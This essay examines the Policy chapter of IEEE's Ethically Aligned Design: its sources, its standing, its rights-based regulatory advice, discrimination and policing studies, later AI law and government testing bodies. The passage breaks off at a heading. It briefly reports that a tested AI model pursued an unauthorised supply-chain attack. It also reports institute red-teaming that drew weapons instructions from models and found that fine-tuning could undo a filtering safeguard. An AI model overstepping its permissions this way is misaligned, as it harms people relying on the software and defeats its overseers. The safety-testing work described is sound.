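# The Policy Chapter of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and Its Recommendations to Governments on AI

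## What the Policy chapter is, who wrote it and what authority it has

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) is a report of nearly 300 pages on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robots. Volunteer committees wrote it between 2016 and 2019. One of its chapters, Policy, advises governments to base AI policy on human rights, build technical expertise, fund research into ethics and governance, regulate for safety, and inform the public. The chapter first appeared in the draft of December 2017 and was rewritten for the finished report of 2019, where it fills pages 198 to 210.

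IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is an association of engineers, scientists and allied professionals. It had more than 450,000 members worldwide in late 2018, according to IEEE-USA's *RFI Response* (2018), a letter to the US officials who were updating the country's AI research plan. IEEE-USA, the American part of the association, lobbies US policy makers on behalf of about 180,000 of those members. Another part, the IEEE Standards Association, produces technical standards.

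Ethically Aligned Design usually uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) instead of "AI". It defines these as technical systems designed to reduce the need for human intervention in daily life. The term covers robots and self-driving cars as well as software that helps a bank or a court reach a decision.

### Three versions in three years

The IEEE Standards Association launched the programme behind the report in April 2016. The programme is now called the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. In its announcement, the association welcomed anyone committed to the subject, whether as an individual or as a representative of an organisation.

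The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in December 2016. By IEEE's count, more than 100 people contributed to its eight sections, which covered subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons. No section was devoted to government policy. The draft paired each problem, or "issue", with a "candidate recommendation", meaning a proposal still open to public comment. Readers had until 6 March 2017 to respond, and they sent in over 200 pages.

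Version 2 followed in December 2017. The Initiative had grown to more than 250 people, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and it added five subjects: policy, well-being, classical ethics, mixed reality, and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion). Comments were due by 7 May 2018. IEEE had probably extended the deadline, since Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers* gave it as March when Version 2 was released. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments with only the font and spacing changed.

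The finished report, the First Edition, was out by late March 2019. It kept the Policy chapter but left out three subjects that version 2 had covered: autonomous weapons, mixed reality (by then renamed extended reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or exceed human abilities in all areas. IEEE attributed the omissions to "timing reasons" and said it might publish the chapters later, once they had passed review. The First Edition therefore gives governments less guidance on weapons and general intelligence. The Policy chapter mentions drone strikes in passing, but none of its five issues concerns either subject, and no other chapter is devoted to either.

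### The five issues

The chapter opens with two pages of introduction, in which the committee warns that without good policy there may be technical failures, deaths and public controversies, and that these could in turn provoke bad regulation. It then takes up five issues:

1. Make sure that A/IS support internationally recognised legal norms, human rights above all.
2. Develop expertise in A/IS within government.
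3. Put governance and ethics at the core of A/IS research, development, acquisition and use.
4. Create policies that secure public safety and responsible design.
5. Educate the public about the ethical and social effects of A/IS.

Every issue has the same three parts. "Background" describes the problem, "Recommendations" sets out what governments (and sometimes companies) should do, and "Further Resources" is a reading list. The five issues fit into eight pages. The recommendations include 19 bullet points, most of them a sentence or two long, and the surrounding text contains some further proposals.

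The committee could give little evidence at that length. The background on human rights cites particular articles and studies for its examples, such as predictive policing and automated hiring, but citations are sparse elsewhere. For instance, the committee cites nobody for its claim that companies and academics agree that governments lack the technical knowledge to govern A/IS. The reading lists do not help much, because their entries are not matched to individual claims.

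### The Policy Committee

The First Edition names 28 members of the Policy Committee. The committee's founding co-chairs were Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led work on AI and machine learning at the World Economic Forum, and Philip Hall, chief executive of RelmaTech and a member of IEEE-USA's committee on transport and aerospace policy. By 2019 Peter Brooks and Mina Hanna had replaced them as co-chairs, though both founders remained members. Brooks was at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, and Hanna also chaired IEEE-USA's committee on AI policy.

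The members included policy or privacy staff from Intel, Cisco and Microsoft. Academics came from Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Keio, Tohoku, Munich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and others worked at research institutes such as Brookings and the Alan Turing Institute. Advocacy groups had a smaller presence. Corinne Cath-Speth, a doctoral student at Oxford, was a consultant to ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression.

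The chapter advises governments, but only one committee member, Cyrus Hodes, listed a current government post, as an adviser to the AI Office of the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. No member listed an African or Latin American institution, although the executive summary of version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* describes the Initiative as a whole as drawing on six continents. The committee's membership may explain some of the chapter's emphasis on cooperation between government and industry, but the chapter does not record who argued for what.

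Hodes and another member, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, also sat on the expert group on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that adopted its own AI principles in 2019. They could have carried ideas from either group to the other, but their membership in both does not establish that they did.

### An American source for an international text

Much of the chapter's wording is older than the chapter. IEEE-USA had already issued a position statement, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Development, and Regulation*, and IEEE summarises its priorities for US policy under four heads:

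- a well-qualified AI workforce for government, industry and academia;
- research and development to ensure "continued U.S. leadership in AI";
- regulation that protects public well-being "while fostering a robust AI industry";
- public understanding of the rewards and risks of AI.

Version 2's Policy chapter had five objectives, four of which closely follow this list. The committee changed IEEE-USA's "AI" to "A/IS", dropped the reference to US leadership, and put a new objective, on human rights and international legal norms, first. So the committee added the human-rights framing, which now looks like the foundation of the chapter, to a programme that IEEE-USA had designed for one country.

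The chapter borrowed more than headings from the IEEE-USA statement, and traces of the borrowing survive in the First Edition. Clifford Lau, a member of the IEEE-USA committee that prepared the statement, described its contents in IEEE-USA InSight, the organisation's online magazine. He wrote of "a level of technical expertise that the federal government does not currently possess"; the First Edition has the same phrase with "governments" in place of the federal government. Lau's article and the First Edition both say that self-driving cars will revolutionise transport and reduce traffic deaths, then discuss smart cities, then decision support in the same four fields, in the same order. Lau was summarising the earlier statement, so both texts most likely derive from it.

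In one of the matching sentences, Lau argued that more federal research money would help the economy, bring good jobs, improve public services and "maintain U.S. competitiveness". The committee's adaptation in the First Edition keeps the first three benefits but replaces the fourth with "international innovation and collaboration".

The reading list for the same issue was not changed in the same way. It still contains a supplement to the US president's budget for 2017, an article on China's preparations for an AI race, and two pieces on European projects to build or simulate brains. Lau had used the same topics, federal budget figures and Chinese and European competition, to argue that the United States risked falling behind. In the First Edition, these readings appear under a recommendation for international cooperation.

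The committee probably also drew on a European source. IEEE's European Public Policy Initiative issued a companion statement for the European Union that paid special attention to what it called the "system industry": manufacturing, transport, energy, medical systems and space. The First Edition's fifth issue singles out "system industries" with almost the same list, and the phrase is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely.

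The American text could easily have reached the chapter through people involved in both organisations. Hanna helped to lead both the Initiative's Policy Committee and IEEE-USA's work on AI, and Hall belonged to both organisations. IEEE-USA also took wording from the committee. Its letter of October 2018 repeated the committee's six principles for a rights-based approach almost word for word, and even kept the abbreviation "A/IS", although the rest of the letter mostly uses "AI". IEEE-USA also restored the national purpose that the committee had removed, by presenting the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, from which the committee derived the six, as a way to make American technology "superior, more competitive, and universal".

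IEEE-USA has given two dates for its statement. The 2018 letter dates it to 2016, while Lau, a member of the drafting committee, dates it to 2017. The later year is almost certainly right, because the letter links to a file named "AI0217" and IEEE-USA appears to end such names with a month and year. The file name of its *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which its board adopted on 17 November 2023, ends in "1123". The statement would then date from February 2017, about ten months before version 2.

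The text changed again between version 2 and the First Edition, and an undated article by Brooks and Hanna in IEEE-USA InSight seems to reflect an intermediate draft. Its objective on research already has the First Edition's wording about governance and ethics as "core components", but its objective on expertise still concerns the workforce in general, while the First Edition's concerns government. IEEE-USA has stayed close to its original list, and its *Priority Issues* (2025) still includes a well-qualified workforce, research to ensure US leadership, and regulation that fosters a robust industry.

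### What standing the chapter has

The First Edition presents its recommendations as "guidance for consideration" by governments, businesses and the public. The chapter is not law, and no government has to respond to it. It is also not a consensus standard, which is a technical document that a standards body agrees through a formal procedure and which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Initiative prompted IEEE to start a series of standards projects, numbered from P7000 upwards, but those are separate documents with their own working groups.

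The chapter is not IEEE's official policy. Version 2 came with a notice that its proposals were not formal policy recommendations by IEEE. On the opening page of the First Edition, IEEE states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the position of IEEE or of the authors' employers. A company's name in the list of members therefore does not show that the company agreed with the text. Brooks and Hanna attached a similar disclaimer to their article.

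Under IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), only the Board of Directors can approve a statement on behalf of the worldwide membership, though units such as IEEE-USA may issue their own if these do not conflict with global policy. At IEEE-USA, a statement goes from a volunteer committee to the vice president and council for government relations, then through a communications review, and finally to a board vote. Somewhat oddly, the 2017 statement on US priorities was an official position of an IEEE body, while the chapter that reused its wording for an international audience was only the opinion of a committee.

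After the report was finished, the IEEE Standards Association's Board of Governors passed a resolution supporting the First Edition. The Association's *Global Progress through Technology, Standards, and Policy* includes the resolution among its policy documents as an endorsement of the Initiative's work. This is institutional backing, but it comes from the board that oversees standards and covers the work as a whole, so it does not make the chapter's 19 bullet points on government policy IEEE positions. IEEE also issued its own position statement on the ethics of A/IS in 2019, which is the text to quote for its official view, rather than the Policy chapter.

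The chapter can influence governments only through its arguments, its authors' reputations and IEEE's name. In *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI*, a notice in IEEE's member magazine, Pretz (2019) wrote that thousands of experts had commented on the report's drafts and that the drafts had informed IEEE's collaborations with the European Commission and Parliament, the OECD and the United Nations. She was describing the whole report, not the Policy chapter alone, and she named no law or policy that any of these bodies changed because of it.

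## Protecting rights and safety through regulation

Issue 1, on human rights, and issue 4, on public safety, both concern regulation, and the committee recommends a "rights-based approach" to each.

In a rights-based approach, policy makers ask which human rights are at stake, who holds them (the right holders) and who has to uphold them (the duty bearers, mainly states). A system that saves taxpayers a lot of money and ruins a few people might pass a cost-benefit test, but under this approach those few would still have a claim against the state.

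### The UN Guiding Principles

The committee takes its framework from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, also called the Ruggie principles after John Ruggie, who led the drafting. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They have three parts: states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

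In the 2019 edition, the committee calls the Principles "the internationally recognized legal framework for human rights standards". This is misleading, because the Principles are not binding and create no new obligations in international law. The binding rules are in treaties such as the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, which apply to the states that ratified them. Companies generally have such duties only where national law imposes them.

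The mistake does not invalidate the argument, because the committee could have cited the treaties instead. According to an endnote, the approach is rooted in economic, social, cultural and political rights, which the treaties do protect. But a reader who relied on the chapter would overestimate what companies are legally required to do.

### Six considerations, applied to a benefits agency

The committee says that six considerations for A/IS policy "flow from" its recommendation to use the Principles, but several look closer to the approach UN agencies use in development work, which the committee also cites. The list does not include remedy, the third part of the Principles.

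A hypothetical case shows how the recommendations would work. A national agency buys software that scores disability claims and stops payments to anyone with a low score, including a woman who is entitled to the money.

1. Responsibility: identify the right holders and duty bearers. The woman is a right holder, since one of the 1966 covenants recognises a right to social security. The state is the duty bearer, and it cannot pass that duty to the company that sold the software.
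2. Accountability: states should act in the public interest and open their A/IS policies to scrutiny. The agency would publish what the software does and how often it is wrong. However, the wording covers policies rather than individual decisions, so the agency could publish all this and still not tell the woman why it stopped her payments.
3. Participation: involve right holders, duty bearers and other interested parties. The agency would consult claimants, as well as suppliers, before buying. The committee does not say how much their views should count.
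4. Nondiscrimination: pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. Suppose the software wrongly stops payments to 2% of entitled claimants overall, but to 6% of those with a mental illness. The agency would need to look for gaps like this, which the overall figure hides. The committee sets no limit on how large a gap can be.
5. Empowerment: help right holders to claim their rights. The woman would need notice, reasons, and an appeal to somebody who can restore her payments. That is a reasonable reading, but the committee's own text is one sentence of nine words and mentions none of these.
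6. Corporate responsibility: companies must follow the rights-based approach, and must not willingly supply A/IS to those who will use it to violate human rights. If the supplier learns that the agency never checks the scores, it should press for checks or stop supplying the software.

The list helps identify whom to ask and what to look for, but it doesn't settle whether an agency that has consulted, published and set up an appeals process may still stop payments automatically. The agency's lawyers would probably care most about that question.

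### Two studies of discrimination and policing

The committee cites an experiment on Google's advertising to support its claim that A/IS have affected rights in "job hunting and hiring practices". In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) wrote a program that simulated 1,000 web users. The program set the gender of a random half to female and the rest to male on Google's page for advertising preferences. All the simulated users then visited 100 employment websites and collected the ads on a news site.

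Google showed ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Since the program assigned gender at random, the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference. Datta and colleagues put the probability of a chance result below 1 in 20,000.

The finding is solid but narrow. Datta and colleagues ran five experiments on gender, and only this one gave a statistically significant result. When they repeated it two months later, the coaching ads had almost vanished. They appeared only 48 times, too few to test, and always to men. The ads also offered coaching rather than jobs, and no employer rejected anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about hiring, though it is better evidence about advertising.

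The researchers also could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible. This matters for regulation because outsiders could detect the problem, but only a body with the power to inspect the companies could find who caused it.

The best evidence the committee lists on predictive policing is in its reading for issue 5, on public education. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated a pilot that began in Chicago in 2013. A model used arrest records to estimate people's risk of being murdered. It counted how often the police had arrested each person with somebody who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. The police put 426 people on a list and left local commanders to decide what to do about them.

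The police would not choose the listed people at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one such link, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. Over the next year, being on the list made no significant difference to someone's risk of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but they had already been falling before the list existed. Only 3 of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

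However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on 9 arrests among listed people and 5 in the matched group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers had looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

The evaluation is good evidence that this pilot, as the police ran it, did not protect people. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a catalogue of policing research, rates the evaluation as rigorous and records "no evidence of effect". The evaluation can't show that prediction is useless, because the police barely tried to prevent anything. In over two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Saunders and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy or whether it discriminated by race, and the two groups they compared may have differed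 in ways that nobody measured.

Still, officers apparently used a list of likely victims to find suspects. A rule limiting how police may use the list could have prevented that, but a rule requiring accurate predictions would not have. The benefits agency has the same problem, because a score accurate enough to decide which claims to check first may not be accurate enough to justify stopping someone's income.

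### What regulation should cover

The committee lists subjects that regulation should address but does not define any of them. For each of the main subjects, the table gives a question that might arise in the benefits case.

| Subject | Question for the agency |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the woman know that software scored her claim? |
| Explainability | Can a caseworker tell her which facts lowered her score? |
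| Predictability | Would the same claim get the same score next month? |
| Bias | Do some groups wrongly lose payments more often? |
| Accountability | Who has to answer for a wrong decision? |
| Risk management | What errors would make the agency switch the software off? |
| Data protection | May the agency use her medical records for this? |
| Safety | Could a sudden loss of income endanger her? |

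The chapter's introduction lists bias, but the equivalent list under issue 4 does not. This is probably an editing mistake, since issue 1 focuses heavily on discrimination.

Without definitions, a company could meet some of these requirements on paper only. Google's advertising page, for example, was meant to show users what Google had inferred about them. Datta and colleagues sent simulated users to websites about substance abuse, and 16% of the ads those users then saw were for a rehabilitation centre. A control group saw none of these ads, yet Google's page listed no interests for either group. The centre may have been advertising to people who had visited its own site, but the page did not indicate that either.

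Explainability is harder still, and some readers of version 2 doubted that its benefits always outweighed its drawbacks. Emil Vlad, an engineer, argued in comments published by IEEE that people often use AI for problems too complex for humans to follow. He saw the resulting loss of intelligibility as a trade-off between risk and benefit. Intel's contributors, commenting on another chapter, wanted to balance users' right to an explanation against the burden on system owners. The committee kept explainability in the First Edition without discussing the trade-off. The objection is weaker for the benefits agency, because a simpler model might be adequate and the woman cannot contest reasons that nobody can give her.

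The committee also wants governments to align their rules internationally. It argues that A/IS cross borders and that "globally synchronized policies" can improve safety, innovation and access to the technology while lowering barriers to trade. Companies would then not need a different product for each country. However, countries could just as easily align on weak rules, and the committee does not say what the common minimum should be.

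The largest gap is enforcement. The committee names no regulator, no penalty, and no level of risk at which a system should be regulated. It knew of concrete proposals, since its reading list includes law professor Ryan Calo's argument for a US federal robotics commission. The committee was writing for countries with very different legal systems, and it says that the right response depends on context, but it could still have described a few options. IEEE-USA's 2023 statement on governing AI is a little more specific. It recommends guidance and voluntary standards where flexibility matters, and binding law where enforcement is important.

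### Liability and precaution

The First Edition has a passage on liability that version 2 lacked. The committee observes that the developer, integrator, user and "ultimate customer" of A/IS are often different parties, which makes it hard to apply traditional legal concepts such as agency (when one person answers for what another does on their behalf), strict liability (paying for harm without proof of fault) and parental liability (parents answering for their children).

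In the benefits case, suppose one company developed the scoring model, another confused two date formats when connecting it to the agency's records, and a caseworker followed the resulting score. The developer can blame the integrator, the integrator can say that the agency should have tested the result, and the caseworker can blame the software. Under strict liability, the woman would not have to prove who was careless, but a legislature would still have to decide which of them pays. The committee's terms also fit her case poorly, because the agency is the customer and she never chose the product.

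The committee adds that machine learning may make systems less predictable and that systems increasingly interact. It recommends "legal research and deliberation" but proposes no rule. In its 2023 statement, IEEE-USA asks for legislation that holds designers, developers or deployers accountable for harm to individuals and groups, and that prevents immunity from liability. It also wants courts to allow disclosure of companies' intellectual property, under protective orders, when someone needs it as evidence, which could help a person who was harmed find out whose error caused it.

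In an endnote to the words "risk management", the committee says governments should consider applying the precautionary principle where widespread harm is a serious possibility and scientific understanding is lacking. The principle allows governments to restrict something before they have proof that it is harmful. It probably doesn't apply to the benefits software, because the agency can test the software on old claims and count the errors. It fits better where nobody knows how to measure the danger in advance. Leaving the principle to an endnote is odd, because it bears directly on when a government should stop a system from being used. The chapter's introduction also warns against policies that "unnecessarily hinder innovation", but the committee does not say how to weigh that concern against precaution.

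### Universal rights and local values

Issue 1 is based on rights that belong to everyone. Under issue 3, on research, countries should consider their own ethical principles and develop a framework that reflects "local systems of values and laws". Those local values can conflict with universal rights. For example, a government that does not accept equality between men and women could cite issue 3 to defend a benefits system that favours men.

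The obvious way to reconcile human rights with national discretion is to treat the rights as a minimum and leave countries free to choose above it. A country could then decide how generous its disability benefit is, or forbid fully automated refusals, but could not exclude a minority from the benefit. The committee probably intended this, since it says in issue 4 that policies should remain founded on rights, but it never says which prevails in a conflict. It also leaves the choice of vulnerable groups "to be determined locally", which is sensible where local officials know who is at risk but dangerous where those officials are themselves a threat to these groups.

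Vlad went much further towards local choice, proposing that engineers make A/IS as ethically neutral as possible and that users load their own ethical values as settings. That would make products easier to sell across cultures, but the benefits agency would then choose the values, and the woman would be subject to the results. The proposal is incompatible with the First Edition's emphasis on human rights, at least where the user is a government.

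### What changed after public comment

Version 2's regulation objective included "fostering a robust AI industry", a phrase taken from IEEE-USA. The First Edition drops it. This is an improvement, because a regulator responsible for both protecting rights and safety and fostering the industry might go easy on a commercially important company. The committee still promises that effective governance will encourage innovation, and IEEE-USA's 2023 statement still calls for a "strong domestic AI industry".

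Version 2 also proposed research into universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their means. Intel's contributors replied that governments should first study more basic questions, such as which sectors A/IS would affect and whether the effects would fall evenly. The First Edition no longer mentions basic income and calls more vaguely for attention to employment and income.

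The third removal is harder to defend. Version 2 recommended that governments lift barriers to reverse engineering, which means taking a system apart to learn how it works. Researchers who suspect discrimination may need to do this, since outside experiments, like the one on Google's ads, often cannot identify the cause. The First Edition drops the recommendation, though its reading list still includes an article about a US hacking law that hampers such research. In 2023 IEEE-USA again asked the US government to clarify whether and how people may reverse engineer proprietary AI systems.

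Rights groups such as ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sent comments on version 2, as did companies and private individuals. Intel went through the Policy chapter almost line by line. It asked the committee to add NGOs to the experts whom governments should consult, and the 2019 First Edition includes them. It also wanted "policies" in place of "regulation". The heading of issue 4 now begins "Create policies", although the executive summary still uses "Regulate". The committee did not adopt Intel's proposal that regulators rely on voluntary, industry-led standards as far as possible. Intel may not have caused the changes that were made, since others may have asked for them too.

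One of Intel's proposed edits concerned the duty of companies not to supply A/IS to human rights abusers. Intel wanted to limit the duty to what companies are aware of, so it replaced "willingly" with "knowingly". It also weakened the duty by changing "must" to "should", but widened it to cover customers who "could" violate rights rather than those who "will". The committee kept its own wording.

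Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, complained that self-regulation had failed in banking, cars, drugs and tobacco, and asked for unbiased third-party checks. The First Edition partly meets his request by calling for independent certification and audit, but it does not adopt his view of self-regulation.

Two other readers wanted ordinary people to have more say. Andrew McStay of Bangor University asked for a way to include lay citizens' views. Lachlann Tierney, a researcher at Australia's Institute of Public Affairs writing in a personal capacity, wanted democratic input "at a grassroots level" in place of a largely expert-based approach. The First Edition does not really satisfy them. Issue 1 encourages right holders to participate, but issue 4's list of whom to consult on regulation includes only "expert stakeholders" from academia, industry, NGOs and government, so the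 woman in the benefits case would be represented only if an NGO spoke for her.

### The recommendations beside later law

Legislators have since specified much of what the committee left open, though similarity to the chapter does not show that they drew on it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest match in subject matter. It bans some uses and classes others as "high-risk", which brings duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The high-risk class includes software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, tools for targeting job advertisements, and police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. The invented agency's software and both of the studied systems would therefore probably count as high-risk.

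Under the Act, the agency would have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and the woman could ask for an explanation of the decision. National authorities can impose fines, which for banned uses reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses like these to December 2027 at the latest.

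The EU's revised 2024 product liability directive extends strict liability to software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, so the woman could not use it to recover her missing payments.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the UN Guiding Principles, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. It also requires them to provide remedies, which are missing from the committee's six considerations. It is less strict about private firms that are not acting for public authorities, and allows each state to decide how to address the risks from them.

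US federal policy has moved away from the chapter's recommendations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed agencies to protect civil rights and required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

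The committee did not foresee special duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its examples are systems built for a particular task, such as sentencing or hiring, where a regulator can identify whose rights are affected. A general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators have regulated the developer and used the computing power spent on training as a rough measure of danger. The EU's Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

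## Expertise inside government and understanding among the public

Issue 2 of the First Edition concerns what governments know about A/IS, and issue 5 concerns what the public knows. In both, the committee assumes that better knowledge leads to better decisions. In the benefits case, the agency needs someone who understands the software in order to follow good rules, and the woman who lost her payments cannot object unless she knows that software was involved.

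### The case for expertise in government

Issue 2 starts from the uncited claim that companies and academics agree governments lack the expertise to govern A/IS. An endnote in IEEE's First Edition does name four bodies that had made similar recommendations: the US National Science and Technology Council, a council of Japan's Cabinet Office, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project at Stanford University. Three are public bodies, so the list is better evidence that governments admitted the problem than that companies and academics agreed on it.

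The committee also seems to have taken some of its wording from the Stanford study. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Stone and colleagues called for experts who can analyse how AI, the goals of government programmes and society's values interact, and the committee's sentence is almost the same. The committee left out their reason, which was that officials who can't assess a system may refuse a good one, or take the supplier's word and approve a bad one. The benefits agency, for example, might accept a low overall error rate without asking whom the errors affected.

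### Three routes, at three speeds

The committee first suggests fellowships and staff rotation, in which a technologist spends an extended period in a political office or a policy maker spends one at an organisation that works on technology policy. Such placements can start within months, and a good fellow could soon tell a minister what is missing from a supplier's test results. But fellows usually leave after a year or two, about when they have learned how the department works. The suggested hosts for policy makers are mostly advocacy groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Privacy International and ARTICLE 19. Officials placed there would learn how systems harm people, but probably not much about how engineers build and test them.

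Governments can also share practices with each other on subjects such as consumer protection and job losses from automation. The committee suggests adding A/IS to existing meetings, such as those on the EU's data protection law. This is inexpensive and could help within a year or two. However, governments can't learn from each other how to test a system until at least one of them has built the ability. Britain has since done so with its AI Security Institute. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute is becoming a blueprint for other governments, and the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models with some similarities to the institute's approach.

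The committee wants science, technology and ethics taught from primary school through to university or vocational courses. This is the slowest route, since a child who was six in 2019 will finish a first degree in about 2034. It may be worthwhile, but it comes too late to help with any decision governments have faced so far, and most of the graduates may prefer to work for companies.

The education proposal fits the rest of issue 2 badly because it belongs to an earlier aim. Version 2 kept IEEE-USA's aim of a qualified workforce for government, industry and academia. The First Edition narrows this aim to government but still promises, in its passage on schools, to train scientists and the supervisors of critical systems. The narrower aim is better because it is clear who has to act, and anyone can check whether a ministry employs people who understand the technology. But it obscures the difficulty,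 easier to see in version 2, that governments and companies recruit from the same pool of people.

### What governments have built

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the clearest example of the expertise the committee wanted. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. It tests leading models before and after companies release them, and reported in a review of its own work that it had tested more than 30. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and had induced models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

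In an October 2026 evaluation, for example, the institute's researchers examined a safeguard for "open-weight" protein models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers leave some data out of training so that the model never learns from it. In its summary, the institute judged this filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which means that someone who downloads the model might restore the missing abilities with further training. An official who read only a developer's report might have learned that the filter worked. A government needs people who can retrain a model, and the computers to do it on, to find out whether a user could undo the filtering.

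Testing is expensive, though. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's July 2026 warning that developers and policy makers may underestimate a model if they spend too little computing power on evaluating it. A government with a small budget could therefore run a test correctly and still wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

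Testing can also create risks. Among its October publications, the institute listed an investigation of an "AISI incident" in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. The committee treated expertise as a way to manage risks from A/IS and did not consider that expert staff might create some.

The US equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The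 centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had become the centre's informal supervisor. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Congress could make the centre's position more secure. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish it in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center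 measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU has given its experts legal powers. The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, and more than 125 people worked there by 2025. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine companies that refuse access.

All three bodies concentrate on the most capable models or on general-purpose ones. None of them would normally check a program that scores disability claims, so the benefits agency would still need its own experts.

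The US government tried to meet that need through a "talent surge", begun under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, to bring AI specialists into ordinary agencies. A year later the White House reported more than 250 hires. They had little time to establish themselves before the Trump administration began mass dismissals, in February 2025, of federal employees in their first year or two, who have the weakest job protection. On 1 March it closed 18F, a unit of technologists who built digital services for agencies. In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Governments can create fellowships and short appointments quickly, as the committee hoped, but a new government can end them just as quickly.

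### Pay, conflicts of interest and access to models

The committee does not mention pay. Most US civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 a year in 2025, while leading AI researchers can earn several times as much at a company. Fellowships avoid this problem only because people will accept a lower salary for a year or two. The British institute responded by organising itself "like a startup in the government" and offering other attractions, including computing power and early access to models.

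The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited people from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know where to look for problems, and a ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude much of the available expertise. But they may have friends, shares or job prospects at the companies concerned. The committee recommended closer ties between "political and technical communities", but did not recommend that experts declare their financial interests, stay out of decisions about recent employers, or wait before going back to industry.

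Companies can supply money and tests as well as people. In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the lab with up to £200 million in resources. If so, the two developers could contribute twice as much as the state to a lab whose findings may concern their own products.

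In the United States, Scale AI has published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the government centre. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The test may still be good, but the centre needs enough expertise to check that itself.

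Access may matter more than pay. An expert who can't examine a model has to rely on what its developer chooses to disclose. The committee asked for experts but did not consider what they would be allowed to inspect. Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to models because companies cooperate, and no British law requires them to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the British institute's work, but companies can still refuse the institute access. The EU's legal power is a better basis for access than voluntary cooperation.

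### What the committee wants the public to know

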